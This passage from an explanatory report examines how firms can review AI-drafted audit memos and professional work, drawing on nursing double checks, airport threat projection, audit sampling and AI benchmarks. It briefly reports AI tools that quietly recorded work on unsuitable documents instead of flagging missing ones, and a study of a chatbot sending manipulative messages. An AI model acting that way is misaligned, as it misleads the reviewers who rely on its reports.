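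The same could happen with a memo that covers loans and major customers in detail but says under "Legal claims" that the tool could not reach a conclusion. A hurried manager may take this to mean there was little to find. The missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, as it does when an assurance report leaves out a subcontractor, so a firm could require the reviewer to complete every withheld part from the source before approving the memo. A real tool would also have a harder task than the one in the experiment, because it would have to detect its own errors without being given the correct answers.

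### A second person

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a classic study described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. A second nurse would therefore have to check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double checks, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks work better than single ones. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent.

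*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of these were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, shows how this happens. The hospital required two nurses to sign for each medicine, and staff found primed checks a practical way to get the second signature when they were short of people and time. Some also thought a full check was pointless when they knew the patient and the dose. One nurse said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An audit manager might think the same about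 a tool's fifth monthly memo if the first four were right.

A second reviewer catches fewer errors after seeing that the first reviewer approved the work. They expect the work to be correct, so they look for confirmation. Each reviewer can also assume that the other checked carefully. In the imaginary audit, the manager had seen an earlier approval before reviewing the work.

An independent check starts from the original. The second nurse reads the doctor's order, compares it with the prepared dose, and only then looks at what the first nurse recorded. The firm's software could similarly hide the associate's edits and sign-off until the manager has compared the minutes with the memo. Like an external auditor's reperformance of internal auditors' work, this is expensive because it repeats work already done. A firm could reserve it for a sample of memos and those where an error would matter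 most.

### A second AI model

A second model can reread every document at little cost. The FRC suggests this as one safeguard, since models with different capabilities and biases may notice different errors. It considers that even the same LLM can review the work meaningfully if the new prompt sets different priorities. For instance, the first prompt might ask for a concise summary and the second for every possible legal claim that the summary omits.

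An AI reviewer makes errors too, and it may do worse in use than in tests. *AI Watchdog* used warnings from an LLM chosen as the best of nine candidates. The LLM agreed with the script 92% of the time on the messages used to choose it, but closer to 80% during the experiment. Part of that drop is expected when a model is chosen for having the top score on a small test. A firm that chooses a reviewing model this way should test it again on new documents.

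Repeating a task and taking the majority answer removes some errors but not others. Lopez and colleagues also put dangerous next steps into their fictitious clinician's notes and ran each model 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death. Counting only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs lowered the figure to 5.3%. For steps that could cause moderate harm, it fell from 54.6% to 23.0%. A majority vote therefore filtered out many occasional mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that a model makes in most of its runs.

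The reviewing model may also accept what it reads too readily. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether LLMs looking for security weaknesses in software rely too heavily on assurances from another program. One remedy it tests is making the LLM commit to an answer before it sees the other program's result, as one might with a person. Lopez and colleagues found that telling models the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading clinical notes, while keeping the benefit of good ones.

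For the board minutes, a firm could give the second model only the minutes, ask it to list the significant matters, and then have it compare that list with the memo. The model should not see the associate's approval. A model from another developer would be more independent, though the two models could still make the same errors, like the two tools that read the same lease. Auditors similarly ask a bank for confirmation instead of asking the client for a second printout.

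A person still has to decide which of the second model's objections are right, and false alarms take time. If the second model raises no objections, a manager may stop looking for errors, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulation overlooked events that their computer aid failed to announce. The studies described here did not test AI reviewers on audit memos or legal filings, so a firm would have to measure how many additional errors such a reviewer finds.

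### Planted errors

Weapons are so rare in airport baggage that a screener may search for a long time without finding one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it. The false threats keep screeners practised at finding real ones, and airports can use the results to identify screeners who miss too many.

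A firm could plant errors in AI drafts for the same purposes, telling reviewers about the practice but not which drafts contain errors. In auditing terms, human review is a control, and planted errors would test whether it works. They would also give reviewers quick feedback, which reviewers rarely get when they miss a real error.

Planted errors have to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected images sometimes contain visual artifacts or implausible scenarios, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, planting an absurd company name in a draft would do little to test whether a reviewer can spot a missing loan condition. A firm could reuse real errors from its certification tests, including omissions, which it can plant by deleting a passage.

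An airport can clear a projected gun from the screen because the bag never contained it. A planted error is in the document itself, and if it stays there, the firm has created a real error. A safe procedure might work as follows:

1. Someone outside the team locks the original AI draft, plants the errors in a copy and logs each one.
2. The software prevents anyone from sending the copy to the client or using it in other work.
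3. As soon as the reviewer approves the copy, the software reveals every planted error, whether or not the reviewer found it.
4. The reviewer transfers genuine corrections to the original draft, and the firm issues only that version.
5. A second person checks the final document against the log before issue and confirms that no planted error remains and every deleted passage is back.

The reviewer should also reconsider any decision that a planted error influenced. For example, if the altered memo said a lender had waived a breach, the reviewer may have lowered a risk rating elsewhere in the file. Planting errors only in non-urgent work would leave time to correct such decisions.

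A practice file avoids these dangers. Hospitals have used simulated rooms with deliberate hazards, which put no patient at risk. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and they completed a median of just one of the seven steps in the required double check. People may be more careful in an exercise than in ordinary work, so the catch rate on practice files could be higher than on live work.

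### Training and warnings

Regulators mention training on automation bias more than any other remedy, and the FRC includes it in its guidance. Such training is easy to organize and document, but there is only weak evidence that a general warning helps people find more errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

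*AI Watchdog* offers a more direct comparison. Participants who learned about manipulative techniques before using the chatbot reported more of its manipulative messages, but the effect on whether they followed its recommendations was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Only the warnings that appeared beside the messages clearly changed what people did. Each group had just 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect from briefing. It also tested deliberate manipulation, whereas most errors in professional drafts are unintentional.

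Warnings can lose their effect if they appear too often. *Who Does What?* refers to "alert fatigue" among physicians. The standard notice that AI can make mistakes appears on good and bad output alike, so it gives a reviewer no reason to look harder at any particular sentence. For a document with handwriting on it, a warning that the tool often misses handwritten amendments would be more useful.

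The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which favours practice with the actual tool over a general lecture on bias. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who had used AI tools in their work recovered all of their lost accuracy when the model withheld its wrong predictions, while the others recovered only a quarter. But the experienced group also included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that AI may help doctors more when they are also trained to use it.

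### Evidence and costs compared

| Method | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own view before the draft | Moderate against wrong advice; no overall gain over seeing the AI first in a trial of physicians | High, because the reviewer must read the source |
| Required questions | Mixed; recent tests found no clear benefit | Low to moderate |
| Exact citations | Promising; one randomized study found better accuracy and speed, but did not test citations separately | Low once the tool works |
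| Explanations | Mixed; they help most when they make checking easy | Low |
| Withholding doubtful output | One experiment, with a partial gain in accuracy but many missed treatments | Moderate, because a person must complete the gaps |
| Independent second person | Limited; few real double checks are independent | High |
| Second person who sees the first approval | Observations of nurses found no significant benefit | Moderate |
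| Second AI model | Indirect; repetition removes some errors but not consistent ones | Low, plus time spent on false alarms |
| Planted errors | Established in airports but untested on professional drafts | Moderate, with serious harm if an error remains |
| General training on automation bias | Weak on its own | Low |
| Specific warnings during review | One small experiment, on manipulation | Low |

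## How much checking is enough?

No review method finds every error in a draft, and the methods most likely to reveal omissions, such as reading the source first, also take the most time. A firm therefore has to decide when to stop checking. Auditors use a simple formula to help make a similar decision about a company's accounts.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it down into inherent, control and detection risk. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it. Auditors often multiply them:

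audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor sets the inherent risk for sales at 100%, expects the company's controls to miss a material misstatement half the time, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. The detection risk can then be at most 5% ÷ (100% × 50%), or 10%. If the company had no effective controls, the limit would be 5%, and the auditor would need more evidence. The FRC's trade-off between testing a tool and reviewing its output follows the same logic.

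The appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into two factors, with the caveat that the model is not a complete mathematical formula. It also assumes a negligible chance that an auditor who examines a document will miss a misstatement in it. Biro's experiment with physicians showed that the chance of missing an error is far from negligible for AI drafts.

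### Errors left in a draft

A firm can adapt this reasoning to an AI draft by putting the tool's error rate in place of inherent and control risk, and the reviewer's misses in place of detection risk:

errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

This formula is an illustration and does not come from any auditing standard. It gives an average number of errors, whereas the audit risk model gives the probability that a material misstatement remains undetected.

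Suppose an AI-drafted report contains 400 factual statements and 2% of them, or eight, are wrong. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors leaves 3.2 on average. If a second reviewer also finds 60%, independently of the first, 1.28 remain. But people tend to overlook the same difficult errors. If the second reviewer finds only 30% of what the first one missed, 2.24 remain.

| Review | Average errors left | Chance that no errors are left |
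|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.03% |
| One reviewer | 3.2 | 4% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated misses | 1.28 | 28% |
| Two reviewers who miss many of the same errors | 2.24 | 11% |

The last column assumes that every statement has the same chance of being wrong, whether or not the others are. Even after the best of these reviews, most such reports would still contain at least one error.

A 2% error rate is realistic for current tools. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven AI models complete 45 workpapers for fictitious companies. Workpapers are the documents in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 96% of the marking criteria, but each workpaper had about ten criteria, and only 69% of its workpapers met all of them. The researchers also gave models completed workpapers to review and correct. Claude Opus 5.5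 reduced the share of unmet criteria from 12.7% to 5.4%, a catch rate of about 57% after subtracting any errors it introduced.

Suppose a better tool gets only 0.2% of the 400 statements wrong, and a complacent reviewer catches only 20% of the errors. The draft starts with 0.8 errors on average and ends with 0.64 instead of 3.2, with a 53% chance of containing none. The reviewer now removes an average of 0.16 errors instead of 4.8, so the firm pays for about six reviews to remove one error. The firm might get more from the same hours if the reviewer looked for omissions, which this count leaves out.

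### What a clean sample can prove

A reviewer might check only some of the 400 statements, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all statements is wrong, the chance of a clean sample of n statements is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact version of the 3 ÷ n approximation. The bound is about 5% for 59 clean checks and 1% for 299. The PCAOB gives a similar example for tests of a company's controls. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two failures, the auditor could conclude that the risk is too high.

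*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that an exact formula also allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence and raises the bound to 7.5% for 59 checks.

An error rate of 5% would still mean 20 errors in 400 statements. The bound also describes the draft as a whole, and one part may have a higher error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains that the 3 ÷ n rule also applies to subgroups. If only ten of the 59 checks concerned handwritten documents, the exact bound for those documents would be about 26%.

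*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing evidence of harm from medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied. The same question applies to a reviewer. If the person who checked the 59 statements recognizes only 60% of the errors they examine, the upper bound rises from about 5% to about 8%.

A clean sample offers little reassurance when one particular error would be serious. Suppose one of the 400 statements wrongly reports that the manufacturer's lender waived a breach of its loan terms. A random sample of 59 has a 15% chance of including that statement, and a sample of 299 still has a 25% chance of missing it. The PCAOB expects auditors to individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the amount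 they can tolerate. A reviewer of an AI draft could similarly check every statement that might change the conclusion and sample the rest.

Checking a sample of the draft's statements cannot reveal an omission. The PCAOB makes the same point about unrecorded sales, which an auditor would look for by selecting shipping documents and tracing them to the sales records. For the board minutes, the reviewer could select passages at random and look for each important one in the memo. This would give a rough idea of how often the tool leaves things out, but it would probably miss the omission of a single legal claim.

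### Estimating the errors that remain

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in drafts. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

If the reviewer also found six real errors in the same draft, the draft probably contained about ten (6 ÷ 0.6), so about four remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 60% gives a range of roughly one to 11 remaining errors. That range is a little too narrow, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewer finds.

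The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cautions that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In the experiment, AI reviewers checked short AI-drafted briefs on companies' results, some with one planted error. They caught 89% of the errors in which a figure was taken from another company in the same brief, leaving an obvious duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If the six real errors found were of a kind that the reviewer catches only 30% of the time, the draft originally contained about 20, and about 14 remain.

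Software engineers have another method, capture-recapture, which does not require planted errors. According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced it to software inspections in 1992 to estimate the faults that inspectors had missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. Two people review the draft separately. If they find a and b errors and m of those are the same, the estimated total is:

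a × b ÷ m

If one reviewer finds six errors, another finds five, and three of these are the same, the estimated total is ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain.

This method fails when both reviewers overlook the same difficult errors. Suppose a large set of drafts contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers finds 60. The second reviewer's 60 include only 12 of the 40 that the first missed, so both found the other 48. The formula gives a total of 75 errors. Since the reviewers have found 72 different errors, the firm would believe that only three remained, when there are actually 28.

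### Errors that are hard to count

An error rate is only meaningful if people agree on what counts as one error. If an AI tool gets the term of a lease wrong, the liability, the interest cost and a note to the accounts may all be wrong too. A reviewer could count that as one error or four, and correcting the lease term might fix all four.

Some serious faults involve no false statement. Auditors who examined the workpapers in Huang and colleagues' experiment found that some AI tools had checked customers' payments against the client's own list of receipts instead of a bank statement. Even if every figure agreed and the error count was zero, the evidence would be too weak, because the client could have made up the list. When required documents were missing, other tools recorded work on whatever documents they had instead of leaving the item open. A reviewer has to know what the test was for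 to notice either problem.

Errors may also share a cause. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each workpaper eight times and passed 69% of all attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44% of the workpapers, compared with about 5% if its failures had been scattered at random, so its failures were concentrated in particular workpapers. A firm that knows which workpapers a tool often gets wrong can spend more of its review time on those.

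### Review time against time saved

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of AI models on professional tasks, shows how much of the time saved can go on checking. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than an expert, but graders preferred it to an expert's work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes:

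4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

The saving is then only 44 minutes per task. This is probably an underestimate, because graders considered many of the losing drafts acceptable, and an employer would usually have to review a person's work too. Lijo calculates that even if correcting a bad draft took no time, the review would prevent GPT-5 from making experts more than 3.6 times faster. *GDPval* also does not count the damage from catastrophic mistakes that the review misses. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts would be catastrophic if used.

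Models have improved since 2025, and the potential time saving in audits is large. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the AI tools typically took seven to 12 minutes per workpaper, while auditors estimated the same work would take them two to 12 hours. Those figures exclude senior review and corrections. The tools also gave overlong explanations of how they reached an answer, wrote in fragments and formatted their workpapers badly, which slows review. If a four-hour workpaper takes two hours to check, the firm cannot save more than two hours, however fast the tool is.

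The time saved must also exceed the time spent fixing any additional errors. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task to find the break-even point, which is how long each error can take to fix before the saving is lost. Suppose that not reading the board minutes saves four hours per audit and causes the team to miss something important in an additional 2% of audits. The break-even point is 4 ÷ 0.02, or 200 hours per omission. A missed lawsuit that forces a company to correct its published accounts could easily take longer to put right.

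Even fairly quick corrections can cancel out the time an AI tool saves. Lijo applies the method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants who used it after some training took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The tool therefore saved time only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

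### Why reviewers may check too little

A firm's reviewers need a realistic estimate of the tool's error rate to decide how much to check. In part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. AI reviewers given the correct rate let no errors through. Reviewers told it was 3% looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with an error. Under the times Lijo had set, for each brief they saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of later work. Reviewers corrected every error their checks exposed, so the whole loss came from skipped checks. The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions stated how much time checks and missed errors would take, so people might behave differently.

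In a simplified mathematical model, Lijo finds that overestimating a tool's reliability is generally worse than underestimating it. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A reviewer who believes the tool is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later because of missed errors. One who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven minutes.

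Under the same model, a better tool may save time without improving the final work. Suppose correcting an error takes 10 minutes before the firm issues the document and 600 minutes afterwards. A reviewer minimizes total time by checking each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, but for less than one minute if only 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The final work improves only when the tool's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking takes more time than it saves.

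To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below that threshold, a firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error took 1,000 hours to correct instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 0.008%, and the firm would have to check about 36,000 drafts without finding an error. Testing alone is therefore unlikely to justify skipping review where a missed error could take very long to correct.

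The reviewer may not bear the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that workers can rationally check less than their employer wants, even without automation bias. By Lijo's formula, if a missed error loses the firm 600 minutes but loses the reviewer only 60 minutes of their own time, checking saves the reviewer time only if more than 10% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer would have no selfish reason to check a tool that errs in 5% of drafts, although the firm would want them to.

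### Where to spend the time

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision. A firm can apply the same reasoning to a single statement in a draft. Ignoring the time it takes to make the correction, a check is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × catch rate × cost of the error > time to check

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the memo is wrong about the lender's waiver, and an undetected error would take 100 hours to fix. Checking the meeting minutes takes perhaps three minutes and would almost certainly reveal the error, so it saves about an hour on average. If a director's job title has a 2% chance of being wrong and would take ten minutes to correct later, checking it saves an average of 12 seconds.

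Few firms could estimate these numbers for every statement, but firms can sort statements by the consequences of an error, whether someone could correct it later, and how easy the statement is to check.

| What the AI tool produced | Consequences of an error | Can someone correct it later? | How to check it | Sensible effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director's job title in an internal memo | Minor | Easily | Look at one page | Check a sample |
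| A statement that a lender waived a breach | Serious | Not easily after the audit report is out | Look at one page | Check every time |
| A statement that the minutes mention no legal claims | Serious | Not easily after the audit report is out | Read all the minutes | Read them |
| A discount rate for valuing a division | Serious | Not easily after the audit report is out | Requires valuation expertise | Ask a specialist |
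| An email to a client's supplier | Possible breach of confidentiality | No | Read the email | Approve it before the tool sends it |

A firm has no good reason to skip an easy check of a serious statement. Difficulty does not make a statement safer to leave unchecked, so when the check is hard, the firm has to find the time, hire someone with the expertise or leave the statement out.

Making checks quicker can therefore be as valuable as making the tool more accurate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the search for mistakes in American food benefit payments, comparing ordinary review of the riskiest categories with a combined approach in which staff also checked individual items flagged by AI. In places where both could meet the target, ordinary review typically cost 8.0 times as much as the combined approach if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and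 4.2 times as much if it took ten. Links to exact passages could similarly make an AI-drafted memo quicker to check.

These calculations apply only where the rules leave a choice, which the English rule on AI legal research does not.
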